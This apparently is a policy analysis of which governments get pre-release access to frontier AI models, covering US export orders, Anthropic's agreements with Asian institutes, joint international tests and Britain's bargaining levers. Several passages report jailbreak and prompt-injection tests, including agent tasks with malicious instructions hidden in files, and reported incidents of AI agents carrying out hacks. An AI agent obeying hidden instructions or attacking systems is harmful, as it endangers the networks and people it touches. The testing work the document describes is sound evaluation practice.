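The Commission also has to consider how Washington would react to a fine or an order against an American AI company. In August 2025 Trump threatened to raise tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered discriminatory, and to limit exports of American technology and chips to them. That December the Commission fined the social network X €120 million under a different law, the Digital Services Act. The US Trade Representative's office then threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named Mistral as a possible target.

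These threats concerned other digital rules, and none mentioned model evaluations. They are still relevant to the AI Act because Europe depends on American chips to train and run its own models. If the US government responded to an Article 92 order with export restrictions, Europe could lose computing power it needs for its AI companies and for testing models.

The Commission fined X despite the earlier threat, so American pressure does not always stop enforcement, but it may make the Commission slower and more careful. That would fit its choice to begin with simple requests, although a new regulator might well have begun the same way without any pressure. The Commission has also been hoping for a change in Washington. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that the EU renewed its push for a global AI agreement after Trump's party lost both houses of Congress in November. But the president keeps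 most of his power over tariffs and export controls, so the threats could easily return before the next presidential election.

### Do companies share less with a regulator?

RUSI found that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator, which makes sense from a company's point of view. The company gets free advice if AISI finds a dangerous flaw, but may also get a fine if the AI Office finds it. Even a 1% chance of a €600 million fine costs €6 million on average, which could be more than the advice is worth. Voluntary sharing also gives the regulator a reason to ask for more.

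The EU's experience with Mythos seems to support this claim, since AISI had the model in April and ENISA got the successor model in September. But ENISA is a cybersecurity agency and doesn't enforce the AI Act against developers. AISI had also worked with these companies for more than two years, and its tests had already improved their products. Companies might have preferred AISI even if the EU had no regulator.

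The largest developers give their models early to the American institute, CAISI, although its parent department can cut off their foreign sales. This is another reason to doubt that fear of regulators fully explains whom developers share with. They seem willing to share with an authority that can harm them if cooperation earns enough goodwill. The EU can fine a company but can offer it much less, and it has so far had less testing expertise than AISI.

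The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that both companies briefed the European Commission on their models' attacks before announcing them in July. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and the Commission was days away from being able to enforce it. This is some evidence that a legal duty can get information out of a company, though both companies may have wanted to explain themselves before the news broke.

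Supporters of a legal duty argue that developers may stop sharing models voluntarily if the political climate in Washington changes, while a law would stay in force. This argument is good when Washington makes an informal request, as it did in September, because a developer with a legal duty to share a model could tell the White House that it had no choice. The argument is weak against a formal order, which the developer would probably obey.

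EU law doesn't yet clearly require developers to give access to unreleased models. If the White House had asked OpenAI in September to keep its next model from the AI Office, OpenAI could probably have agreed without breaking the AI Act. Britain has received many more early models through voluntary access than the EU has through the law, even after the interruptions of 2026.

The EU could close much of this gap by changing the Act to require developers to give the AI Office each new frontier model for a fixed period, such as 20 business days, before selling it in Europe. A developer could still refuse by staying out of the European market. It could also launch in the United States first, in which case the AI Office might not get the model until well after Americans had started using it.

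## What access do institutes in Asia, Canada and Australia have?

Japan, Australia, South Korea and Singapore have all signed agreements with Anthropic, but none of these agreements is known to promise access to models before release. In July, Kanishka Narayan told MPs that Britain was the only country outside the United States with early access to closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests that Canada and India had none either. His statement would still be true if another country had early access from only one of the three companies, but nothing published about the four Anthropic agreements suggests that any of those countries did.

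### The agreements with Anthropic

Japan's institute was the first to sign, with a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic on 29 October 2025. According to Japan AISI's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025), the two sides agreed to exchange information and best practices on how companies can evaluate their models' abilities, limits and risks. An institute can discuss such methods without receiving a model. Anthropic's announcement similarly described cooperation on evaluation methods and on monitoring trends. It mentioned a joint American and British evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, but no Japanese evaluation of any Claude model.

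The Australian Government (2026) published the full text of its memorandum, dated 1 April 2026. It provides for "technical exchanges and collaborations" with Australia's AI Safety Institute, is not meant to have legal effect, and commits neither side to any future arrangement. Anthropic's (2026) announcement goes a little further and mentions joint safety and security evaluations. A joint evaluation could use an unreleased model, but the signed text doesn't mention one.

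South Korea's science ministry signed its memorandum in June 2026. Anthropic (2026) said it would evaluate the safety of its models in Korean with the Korean institute, and exchange information on cyber threats that involve AI. The US Commerce Department had barred foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 only days earlier, so the Korean institute could have tested only Anthropic's older models when the company announced the agreement.

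Singapore's agreement, from October 2026, is the only one of the four for which Anthropic has publicly addressed early access. The Business Times' *Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models ‘on soil’ in Singapore* reports that Michael Sellitto, who runs the company's policy work in the region, said the agreement gives Singapore no priority access to frontier models before their commercial release. The agreement covers testing and evaluation. CNA's *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government* quotes Anthropic's co-founder Benjamin Mann as saying at the same launch that working with safety institutes was important for understanding new models "as they're being developed", which could otherwise suggest that Singapore would get early access.

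| Country | Date of the Anthropic agreement | What it covers | Models before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | October 2025 | Evaluation methods and trends | Not mentioned in the institute's summary |
| Australia | April 2026 | Technical exchanges and research | Not mentioned in the signed text |
| South Korea | June 2026 | Safety tests in Korean, information on cyber threats | Not mentioned in Anthropic's announcement |
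| Singapore | October 2026 | Model evaluation, testing standards, incident response | No priority access, according to Anthropic |

K Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, had instead publicly asked AI companies for "full transparency immediately" when something goes wrong. Sellitto promised to tell governments about incidents "as quickly as we responsibly can", and The Tribune's *Anthropic opens office in Singapore, partners with government on AI safety* lists incident response among the subjects of the planned exchanges. Early news of an attack by an AI model would be useful to Singapore, but Anthropic will decide when sharing it is responsible.

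Anthropic also hopes to bring its frontier models "on soil" in Singapore. If this means running them in local data centres, the weights would be in the country but presumably still under Anthropic's control, so Singapore's institute would not have its own copy. Hosting the weights locally could make a future American restriction easier to justify, because US export law applies more clearly to weights than to prompts.

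Singapore made agreements with other American companies in 2026. According to CNA, OpenAI's agreement is meant to make the country a hub for applied AI, and Google DeepMind is helping a government agency detect scams on people's devices. Microsoft's agreement with Singapore's media and technology regulator concerns AI safety and security, so it is the most likely of the three to involve model testing. But when Microsoft announced its British and American testing agreements in May, ITPro reported that the company planned to share priorities and methods with other institutes.

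### Canada and India

Canada may learn about unreleased models from Britain. On 13 October 2026, the two governments renewed a partnership between their institutes. They will share information on the risks and capabilities of frontier models, and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The longer statement in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026) adds that they will use Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports. The Five Eyes are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence.

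The promise to "explore" coordinated evaluations doesn't commit either side to running one. A Canadian working at AISI would probably also need the developer's permission to use an unreleased model. Sharing findings is more realistic than direct access. If AISI finds that a new model can break into a common type of network, Canada can warn its banks and hospitals even though no Canadian has used the model. Australia made a similar agreement with Britain in May 2026, covering shared information and joint research.

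India has fewer such connections. It does not belong to the international network through which the other five countries test models together, although the network has tested models in Hindi and Telugu. Narayan's statement is the main evidence that India had no early access, and he may have known more about British arrangements than Indian ones.

### Who received Mythos?

Anthropic gave AISI the first Mythos model for safety testing in April 2026. The New York Times reported that no other government body outside the United States received it for that purpose. Australia had signed its memorandum with Anthropic on 1 April, but its institute could hardly have tested the model, since the Australian Government (2026) still described the institute as "currently being established" on 25 May. The institutes in Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada had existed since 2024, but they didn't receive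 Mythos for testing either.

Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many countries were "extremely interested" in working with AISI, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). AISI published some of its Mythos results, so those countries could use them without having the model, but they couldn't repeat the tests or try the model on the systems and languages that mattered most to them.

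There is no public evidence that any of the six governments later received a Mythos model for safety testing. A company or agency in one of these countries may have received one for cyber defence, as the EU's cybersecurity agency did in September.

The American order of 12 June therefore probably affected these governments less than it affected Britain. Like every other customer, they lost access to Fable 5 for less than three weeks, but none of them is known to have had early testing that the order could interrupt. Britain also went without early testing of Mythos 5.1 for a while.

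### The network's joint tests

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Britain coordinates it, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. The network has published three joint tests, mostly of open-weight models, which members could test without the developer's permission. The American institute helped lead the first test but was not listed as a participant in the other two.

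In autumn 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B on school mathematics, reading comprehension and questions in fourteen languages. They knew some of the tests were too easy for current models, and used them to compare their testing methods. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the model at first scored 89.9% in mathematics in Singapore's test and 96.4% in the American one. The institutes traced the difference to how they had limited the length of the model's reasoning and extracted its final answers. After they fixed this, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%.

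The difference in reading comprehension was larger and did not come from an error. The Americans spent more time on their prompts and told the model to reason step by step, and it scored 82.7 out of 100. With Britain's simpler instructions it scored 73.3. An institute that has a model for only a few days may not have time to improve its prompts, and could easily underestimate the model by that much.

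The second test examined whether safeguards hold in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore's institute used them to test two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, though within about 10 to 15% of the English results. They were weakest against jailbreaks. In several languages, including Cantonese and Malay, the models sometimes gave a warning and then provided part of the harmful instructions.

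An institute could take part in this test without using either model. Singapore ran it in all ten languages, and most of the others checked the answers in the languages they knew. Japan and Australia also ran their own tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) classifies Kenya's role as "extractive collaboration", because Kenya worked on Singapore's results and had no documented right to choose the models or repeat the evaluation. A country's name on a joint report is therefore weak evidence that it had access to even a public model.

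The third test was about agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a large closed model and a smaller open-weight one. Each attempted 156 tasks in each language. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport, while others were harmless requests with a malicious instruction hidden in a file. Human reviewers judged that the closed model handled an average of about 46% of tasks safely, and the open-weight model about 23%.

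These figures are rough. If *p* is the pass rate and *n* the number of tasks, the 95% margin of error for one language is about:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

A pass rate of 46% on 156 tasks has a margin of sampling error of about 8 percentage points either way, not counting any errors in translation. An agent could also fail a task without doing anything dangerous, for example by refusing a harmless request or using a tool incorrectly.

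Seah and colleagues don't name the closed model, so outsiders can't confirm that it was already on sale. It probably was, because the institutes mainly wanted to compare methods and had no obvious need for an unreleased model.

In a separate part of the exercise, testers from Britain, Australia and the EU gave two open-source models a series of hacking puzzles, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The models gained almost nothing from tokens beyond the first million. One of them reached the limit in about 81% of its failed attempts on the harder puzzles, but doubling the limit barely helped. The first Mythos model was still making progress near 100 million tokens on AISI's simulated corporate network. The tasks were different, but an institute that has worked only with weaker models could set its token limit far too low for a frontier model and conclude that the model is safer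 than it is.

The network met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guidance on good testing practice, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). No fourth joint test is publicly known. The guidance should help members produce comparable results, but it doesn't help them get models from developers.

### Why does Britain get more?

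A foreign institute has little power over an American developer, so it has to be useful to get access. AISI's large technical staff has found flaws that OpenAI and Anthropic then fixed. In Singapore, by contrast, Anthropic held a session to train government and civil society experts in evaluating models, in the same week it signed the agreement there. Singapore's institute has experience, having led two of the network's joint tests, but a developer probably expects to learn less from it than from AISI.

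Funding partly explains the difference in staff. The New York Times reports that AISI pays staff below senior leadership up to £145,000 a year, and that many of them turned down much higher pay from AI companies. Some used to work at OpenAI or Google, so they know how developers test their own models. Canada's institute has far less money and would struggle to hire a similar team.

Starting early also helped AISI, which had contacts with the leading developers from the beginning. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, had invested early in Anthropic but sold his stake to avoid a conflict of interest. Once a developer works with one good foreign institute, it gains less from adding a second. If each institute would independently find 60% of a model's flaws, the second would find only another 24%, and the developer would have to protect its model in another country. But an early start can't be the whole explanation,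 since Japan's institute is only a few months younger than AISI.

AISI is also unusually close to Britain's intelligence agencies. Some of its staff came from them, and Adam Beaumont, its interim director in May 2026, had been a senior AI official at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. These staff have presumably passed strict security vetting and can discuss classified threats, which would reassure a company sending a model with its safeguards off. The Asian institutes may have good security, but their ties to intelligence agencies are less visible. Canada and Australia share intelligence with the United States as Britain does, but Anthropic didn't give them the first Mythos model for testing, so sharing intelligence is evidently not enough by itself.

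AISI's published work makes it easier for a company to justify giving it an unreleased model. Security experts widely cited its findings on the first Mythos model. The other institutes have written useful papers on method. For the Seoul meeting, Singapore's institute wrote about testing complete AI systems, and Canada's wrote about what evaluators should disclose. But the network's reports on its second and third tests don't give results for each named model, so they can't support a developer's claims about a particular product. An institute without early access to models can't build a record of early findings, which makes it harder to persuade a developer to give it a first model.

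Staff at the Asian institutes can notice when a model misunderstands a Korean request or gives a dangerous answer in Malay that an English-speaking tester would miss. If a safeguard fails in one language, attackers anywhere can exploit it by writing in that language and translating the answer. Developers therefore have good reason to consult these institutes before a release, and Anthropic's agreement with South Korea already includes testing in Korean. But a company can also find such flaws by hiring native speakers, without giving a foreign government an unreleased model.

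## What can Britain and other countries bargain with?

Britain has some influence over the companies that make frontier models but much less over the US government, which may forbid a willing company to share its models. In June 2026 Anthropic obeyed a Commerce Department letter that it publicly called disproportionate, and no favour or threat from Britain could have changed what the letter required. Pressure on a company helps when the company is reluctant, but when the US government objects, Britain needs to offer American officials something they want or find companies willing to argue its case.

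| Lever | Who holds it | Whom it moves | Cost of using it | Has it worked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to submit models | Britain, if Parliament passes a law | Companies | Later British launches, American retaliation | Untried in Britain |
| Market access and public contracts | Britain, the EU | Companies | Loss of tools the government itself uses | No clear case |
| Research staff and offices | Britain | Mainly Google | Researchers and investment may leave | Possibly, in 2024 |
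| Data-centre sites and power | Countries with spare land and electricity | Companies | Public money and grid capacity | No clear case |
| AISI's expertise | Britain | Companies and Washington | Low, if Britain offers it freely | Yes with companies, possibly with Washington |
| Intelligence ties | Britain and its Five Eyes partners | Washington | Severe, if Britain withholds intelligence | Not in June 2026 |
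| Technology and trade agreements | Most American allies | Washington | Concessions on other subjects | No known case on model access |
| Chip machines and memory chips | The Netherlands, South Korea | Washington | Very high for everyone | Untried on model access |
| Joint action | Several states together | Both | Slow, and members can break ranks | Untried |

### A law on testing

Parliament could require developers to let AISI test their models before selling them in Britain. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, has kept this option open. In August he told Sandle that he cared about the outcome and was not "obsessing only with the mechanism".

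The MPs who questioned him in July now want a law. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists the lack of legal powers over model access among ten gaps in Britain's protections. The committee values AISI's work but points out that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither early access nor action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that the committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session to create a regulator, separate from AISI, that could pause high-risk training and delay or prohibit a release.

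Keeping the two bodies separate could protect AISI's relations with developers, who have been wary of sharing models with regulators. It would not solve the problem of jurisdiction, since the committee notes that most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". Britain can set conditions for selling a model to British customers, but it would struggle to stop a company from training one in the United States.

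A developer could also comply by launching late in Britain. Suppose Britain provides a share *s* of the company's annual revenue and testing delays the British launch by *d* days. If the company loses all its British sales during the delay, the loss as a share of its annual revenue is:

*s* × *d*/365

If *s* is 4% and *d* is 28 days, the company loses about 0.3% of its annual revenue. The 4% is invented, and the real loss would be smaller because customers would keep paying for older models. A company could easily afford to obey the law. But it could just as easily release the model in the United States first and give it to AISI four weeks before the British launch, so AISI would get the model only after its American release.

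Research by the Centre for the Governance of AI found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU, which has stricter rules (cited in Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*).

The wording of a law would matter too. As eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) points out, Parliament would have to decide whether the duty covers only the underlying model or also the agent that customers get, with its tools, network access and permissions. It would also have to decide whether AISI gets a version without safeguards. AISI needed such versions for most of its important findings in 2026, so a duty to hand over only the finished product would give it much less than the voluntary system has.

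The government has so far preferred to amend the existing Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services and their suppliers. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it tabled an AI amendment on 19 October and plans to consult industry and add detailed rules later. Smith, a critic of the amendment, reads it as a very broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models. Miller's *Cyber security*, an opinion article from the software industry, describes a much narrower power to gather information after someone loses control of an AI agent. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

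Even on Smith's reading, the amendment would do little to secure early access. The bill could cover a developer because an energy company or a data centre relies on its model. This might justify inspecting a model already in use, but it is a weak basis for demanding access to a model that nobody in Britain has received. MPs were still debating the bill in late November, and the government had announced no separate bill to make early testing compulsory.

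A credible threat of legislation might influence developers before Parliament passes anything, but the government has not sounded united enough to make that threat. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described ministers as struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has since set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The committee could settle the disagreement, but it had only just been announced at the end of November.

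### Customers, researchers and data centres

Britain could refuse to buy models that AISI has not tested, or keep them off the British market. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported in September that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. A developer would not want to lose the British market or let other countries see that Britain considered its model unsafe.

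The government's plans to use frontier AI make such a ban harder to threaten. Two pilots have used it to find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), and ministers want to expand the pilots. If ministers banned the newest model, the government's own security teams would lose it too.

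Public contracts give Britain little extra influence, because the sums are small for these companies. The government plans to spend £100 million on its new biosecurity laboratory, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. OpenAI and Anthropic may provide twice that in credits, and *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) names Google DeepMind as another partner. If the credits are valued at the companies' own prices, the companies may be contributing more to the lab than the government is. Britain could lose those credits in a quarrel over testing, while losing the lab would hardly affect the companies.

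Britain has more influence over Google, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters and many of its researchers in London. In theory, ministers could use British export controls to restrict the transfer of research from London to California, much as the US government restricted Anthropic. Understandably, they have not publicly proposed this. Google could move the work elsewhere, other companies would hesitate to hire in London, and British researchers would lose jobs in a dispute their employer did not start.

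Britain can also use this leverage in a friendlier way, by keeping London attractive and maintaining good relations with the people who work there. This may have worked already. Google DeepMind was reportedly the only leading developer that had given AISI early access by spring 2024, and its memorandum is the only one that promises access. But the company could have had other reasons for giving access, and its American parent would still have to obey an order from the US government.

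Developers also need land and electricity for data centres. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* cites the journalist Tom Ough's argument that Britain could gain leverage by greatly expanding its data-centre capacity and building on open-weight models. A company with billions of pounds of equipment in Britain would have a stronger reason to stay on good terms with the government.

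Britain has to attract investment in data centres before it can bargain with it, and its industrial electricity is expensive by international standards. A developer that dislikes Britain's conditions can build in Norway or Texas. The data centres would also depend on American chips, so the US government could respond to a dispute by restricting shipments.

### What Washington gets from Britain

AISI's work is useful to the US government as well as to the companies, partly because CAISI is smaller. AISI also studies how quickly Chinese models are catching up, which American officials care about a great deal. It found that the open-weight Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had cyber abilities similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

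Britain gets more from AISI's ability to test models by offering help than by threatening to withhold it. If AISI kept a serious flaw secret from American agencies, it would endanger Americans and give the White House a good reason to exclude it. AISI can instead offer to test a model alongside the Americans and report to them first. Britain would give up little by making this offer, but the offer can't help much if American officials think the National Security Agency already tests models well enough.

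Britain's intelligence ties with the United States can reassure American officials that AISI will keep secrets, but threatening to withhold intelligence would be a poor way to obtain an AI model. Withholding it would damage Britain's own security, and Britain receives a great deal from the United States in return for what it shares. Washington has itself used intelligence to apply pressure. In March 2025 it stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week, and resumed after Ukraine accepted an American ceasefire proposal. Britain's close ties also didn't win it an exemption from the June 2026 order.

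Britain could offer an unrelated concession in return for a promise of model access in a technology or trade agreement. That concession might be politically awkward. After Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, the American lawyer Preston Byrne suggested that Britain might get earlier access if it were not "the global leader in censorship", a reference to its regulation of online speech (The Next Web). He doesn't speak for the US government, but some people in the administration have made similar complaints about European speech laws. A British minister might have to weaken protections for children online to secure a testing window for AISI.

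Such agreements are also easy to suspend. Britain and the United States signed a Technology Prosperity Deal during Trump's state visit in September 2025. The United States suspended it that December over disagreements in other areas of trade. Combining many subjects in one agreement gives each side more to bargain with, but a dispute about food standards can then interrupt cooperation on AI.

### Chip machines and memory chips

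Some American allies control supplies that AI companies can't easily replace. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the American company Micron makes much of the rest. If South Korea stopped exporting this memory, American AI companies would soon have trouble getting new chips.

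China has shown that this kind of pressure can work on the US government. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and many other electronic components. Weeks later the two governments agreed to a truce in which China suspended those controls for a year and the United States suspended one of its own export-control rules, along with other concessions. BIS, the bureau that handled the Anthropic letter, suspended the American rule.

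It would be much harder for the Netherlands or South Korea to do this. ASML's machines contain important American parts, including light sources made in San Diego, so the United States could stop ASML from building them. Most of the machines go to chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea, and a Dutch embargo would hurt those countries before it hurt American AI companies. South Korea relies on American troops for its defence, and its memory makers earn a great deal from American AI companies. The country has an agreement with Anthropic on testing models in Korean, but it would not risk its largest export industry to get a model a few weeks early.

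Britain has no equivalent. The nearest is Arm, a Cambridge company whose designs are in nearly all smartphones and many data-centre processors. But its majority owner is the Japanese group SoftBank, its shares trade in New York, and its American customers already hold licences. Britain would need help from countries that want other things from Washington.

Dutch and Korean chip supplies are more useful for getting American officials to listen than as something to threaten to withhold. Those officials already need both countries' cooperation on exports to China, so a Dutch or Korean minister can raise model access in talks about chips.

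### Acting together

Several countries could ask for access together. In June 2026 American officials reportedly preferred to lift the restrictions on Anthropic for everyone rather than exempt Britain alone, so a joint request may sometimes be easier to grant than a national one. A group that includes the EU, Japan and South Korea would also be a much larger market than Britain.

But Washington could offer one member a private deal. If five governments join and each has an independent 80% chance of turning such an offer down, the probability that all five stay together is:

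0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

Britain would probably receive the first offer, since it already has the best access and the most useful institute. Other members would have reason to doubt that Britain would stay with the group.

Burnham wants G20 leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit during Britain's presidency. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* gives the dates as 27 and 28 November 2027. One of his four proposed safeguards would let independent experts check how developers manage risks. According to 10 Downing Street, AISI will publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham is opening the institute's expertise to other countries.

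He has some support. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, has called for more international cooperation to test new models, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). NDTV Profit reports that Microsoft's president told the BBC that Britain was the best country to lead global AI regulation. Support from American companies could matter more in Washington than support from other governments.

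The G20 works by consensus and can't enforce its declarations, so the United States can block any text or sign one and ignore it. A summit a year away would also come too late to secure access to the next model. The British offer to share AISI's expertise could still help Britain, because countries that rely on AISI's findings would have their own reason to object if it lost access. But the offer could equally persuade American officials that Britain is building a coalition to regulate their companies.

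### Why threats are hard to carry out

A government or company gives in to a threat only if giving in costs less than it expects to lose by refusing. Suppose conceding costs *c*, the threatened penalty would cost *h*, and the target thinks there is a probability *q* that Britain will go through with it. The target should concede only if:

*q* × *h* > *c*

Suppose, using invented figures, that a ban from the British market would cost a developer £500 million and letting AISI test a model would cost it £20 million. The developer should allow the test if it thinks Britain is more than 4% likely to impose the ban. But if sharing the model would break an American order and cost the developer £5 billion, it should refuse even if the British ban is certain, for the same reason that it would probably obey Washington over the EU.

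The risk of American retaliation lowers *q*. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its new tax on digital companies, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. A British ban on an untested American model could provoke a similar reaction, and the government would then have to convince exporters that AI testing was worth higher tariffs on their goods.

Britain has no frontier model of its own, which makes any threat to do without American ones even less believable. In October 2026 someone using OpenAI's tools discovered a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, according to Smith. AFP reports that governments and companies around the world shut down websites while they protected themselves. A country without the latest models would have been slower to look for the next such flaw in its own systems, and a British ban on those models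 would not have stopped attackers elsewhere from using them.

Britain's threats are more believable when carrying them out would do it little harm. Ministers could tell Parliament which developers had refused to provide a model, which would embarrass those companies without depriving British users of anything. They can't do this while the government refuses to list the models AISI receives. Naming companies also wouldn't work well against Washington, because a company could blame the White House, which has been willing to defend its policy through unnamed officials.

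### Why did Washington change its mind in October?

Britain has asked the US government for early access and apparently got it in only one known case, when the White House withdrew its request in October 2026. The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying, and Narayan credited the King's summit with technology executives. In a speech on 12 October, quoted in ANI's *Build machines that serve us*, Narayan also mentioned talks at the United Nations in New York and weeks of work with the US government and developers.

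Public evidence supports little of this except that the meetings took place. *We will not lose control of our destiny* (Stan, 2026) reported on 17 September that the King's summit had produced no commitments. Politico revealed the White House request a week later, so the summit evidently had not settled the matter. The summit may have introduced ministers to executives who later argued for AISI in Washington, which would fit Narayan's account, but no participant has publicly described such a conversation.

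Burnham and Trump met in New York two days before the Politico report and could have discussed AISI, but neither government has published an account of such a discussion. Trump rejected global AI regulation at the same gathering, so Burnham's wider proposals are unlikely to have persuaded him.

Washington might also have changed course for reasons of its own. American agencies may have finished testing the models, in which case the request to wait would have expired without lobbying. OpenAI and Anthropic may have asked for AISI's help, since its work had improved their safeguards. The request had also become public, which let critics in both countries attack a policy that the White House had never announced. More than one of these explanations may be true.

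Britain may have given something in return, such as a promise to share AISI's findings with American agencies first or to delay publishing them. Neither government has mentioned a concession, but neither has published any terms. If Britain accepted a limit on what AISI can publish in exchange for the reversal, the success was smaller than ministers suggest.

British lobbying most likely helped because Washington had little reason to refuse. American organisations already had Mythos 5.1, so keeping it from AISI did little for their head start. The White House could drop an informal request without changing a rule, admitting a mistake or harming American companies. Cancelling a formal order that protected something officials cared about would be much harder.

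One success also leaves the odds for next time very uncertain. If we start by treating every success rate for British lobbying from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the 95% range after one success in one attempt is still about 16% to 99%. June 2026 arguably counts as a failure, since Keir Starmer asked for a British exemption and didn't get one. Including it changes the range to about 9% to 91%. Even that range assumes the two disputes are similar, although one concerned a formal order and the other a request.

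### The case for a guarantee between governments

*Sovereign by necessity?*, a paper by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey, argues that Britain should seek guarantees of access from other governments and not rely on commercial contracts. They published it in August 2026 without peer review because the subject was moving quickly. The university's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) summarises their reasoning. The June order showed that the US government can withdraw a model from foreign users without warning, and AI is becoming more important for attacking and defending computer networks. A hospital or power company that depends on an American model could therefore lose part of its protection if the US government withdrew it.

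A contract with Anthropic can't prevent this, because Anthropic has to obey American orders whatever it has promised its customers. Only the US government can promise not to issue such an order, or to exempt an ally from it. This part of the argument is sound, and it applies to AISI as much as to a power company. But Woodward and Rogoyski are mainly concerned with models used in critical infrastructure, which are usually already on sale. An agreement that protected infrastructure operators but didn't mention testing could still leave AISI without access to unreleased models.

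They also recommend running frontier models on local computers, recording the possible loss of access in national risk registers, investing in skills that a medium-sized country can afford, and continuing to spend on basic security. They think it is almost impossible for Britain to compete directly with the United States and China. Open-weight models are only a partial solution. The US government has reportedly considered restricting the use of Chinese ones at home, and if it asked its allies to do the same, Britain's main supply and its fallback would both depend on American decisions.

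Washington could break any guarantee it gave. It suspended the Technology Prosperity Deal three months after Trump signed it. A treaty would be harder to abandon, but it would need a two-thirds majority in the US Senate. American negotiators would also almost certainly insist on an exception for national security, which was the reason Washington gave for both interruptions in 2026.

An agreement may be worth having even if a government can break it. In September officials stopped AISI's access with a private request, and they had no public commitment whose breach they would have to explain. If the two governments had signed an agreement, Britain could have pointed to the text, American companies could have cited it when asking for permission to share, and an official who wanted to override it might have needed approval from someone more senior. An agreement would probably help more with an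 indifferent administration than with a hostile one.

Woodward and Rogoyski also warn Washington that restricting access could encourage other countries to build their own systems. They compare AI with satellite navigation. Europe funded Galileo, Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou because the United States might deny them its GPS signal. Washington at first opposed Galileo but agreed in 2004 to make it compatible with GPS, so a credible plan to build an alternative can strengthen a country's bargaining position.

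The comparison with Galileo is less helpful to Britain if it acts alone. Galileo began offering services only in 2016, after years of joint European spending. A navigation satellite also remains useful for a decade or more, whereas Anthropic replaced Mythos 5.1 in ten weeks. If Britain can't realistically build a competing model, as Woodward and Rogoyski believe, Washington has little reason to fear that it will try. A joint European or Asian project would be more convincing, but it would take years to affect anyone's access.

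Their case for guarantees has probably become stronger since August. They argued then that AI did not yet find new ways into a network with good basic security, so Britain would get more protection from spending on those basics than from training an advanced model. The two Astra models that later defeated Zero Energy devised new techniques to do it, Help Net Security reports. The network had no human defenders and ran somewhat outdated software, so basic security is still worth paying for. But a country that relies on it alone now needs to know what the newest models can do, so losing early access to them would do more harm than before.

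### Is it "unserious" to rely on AISI?

The Next Web reports Keegan McBride's claim that Britain can't seriously rely on AISI for more than two years, which calls all this bargaining into question. If he is right that Washington now guards its lead in AI as a security asset, AISI's skill will not protect its access, because Washington will object to the arrangement itself.

The October reversal and the early tests that followed did not fit McBride's prediction. But he was predicting a trend over two years, so one good autumn is only weak evidence that he was wrong.

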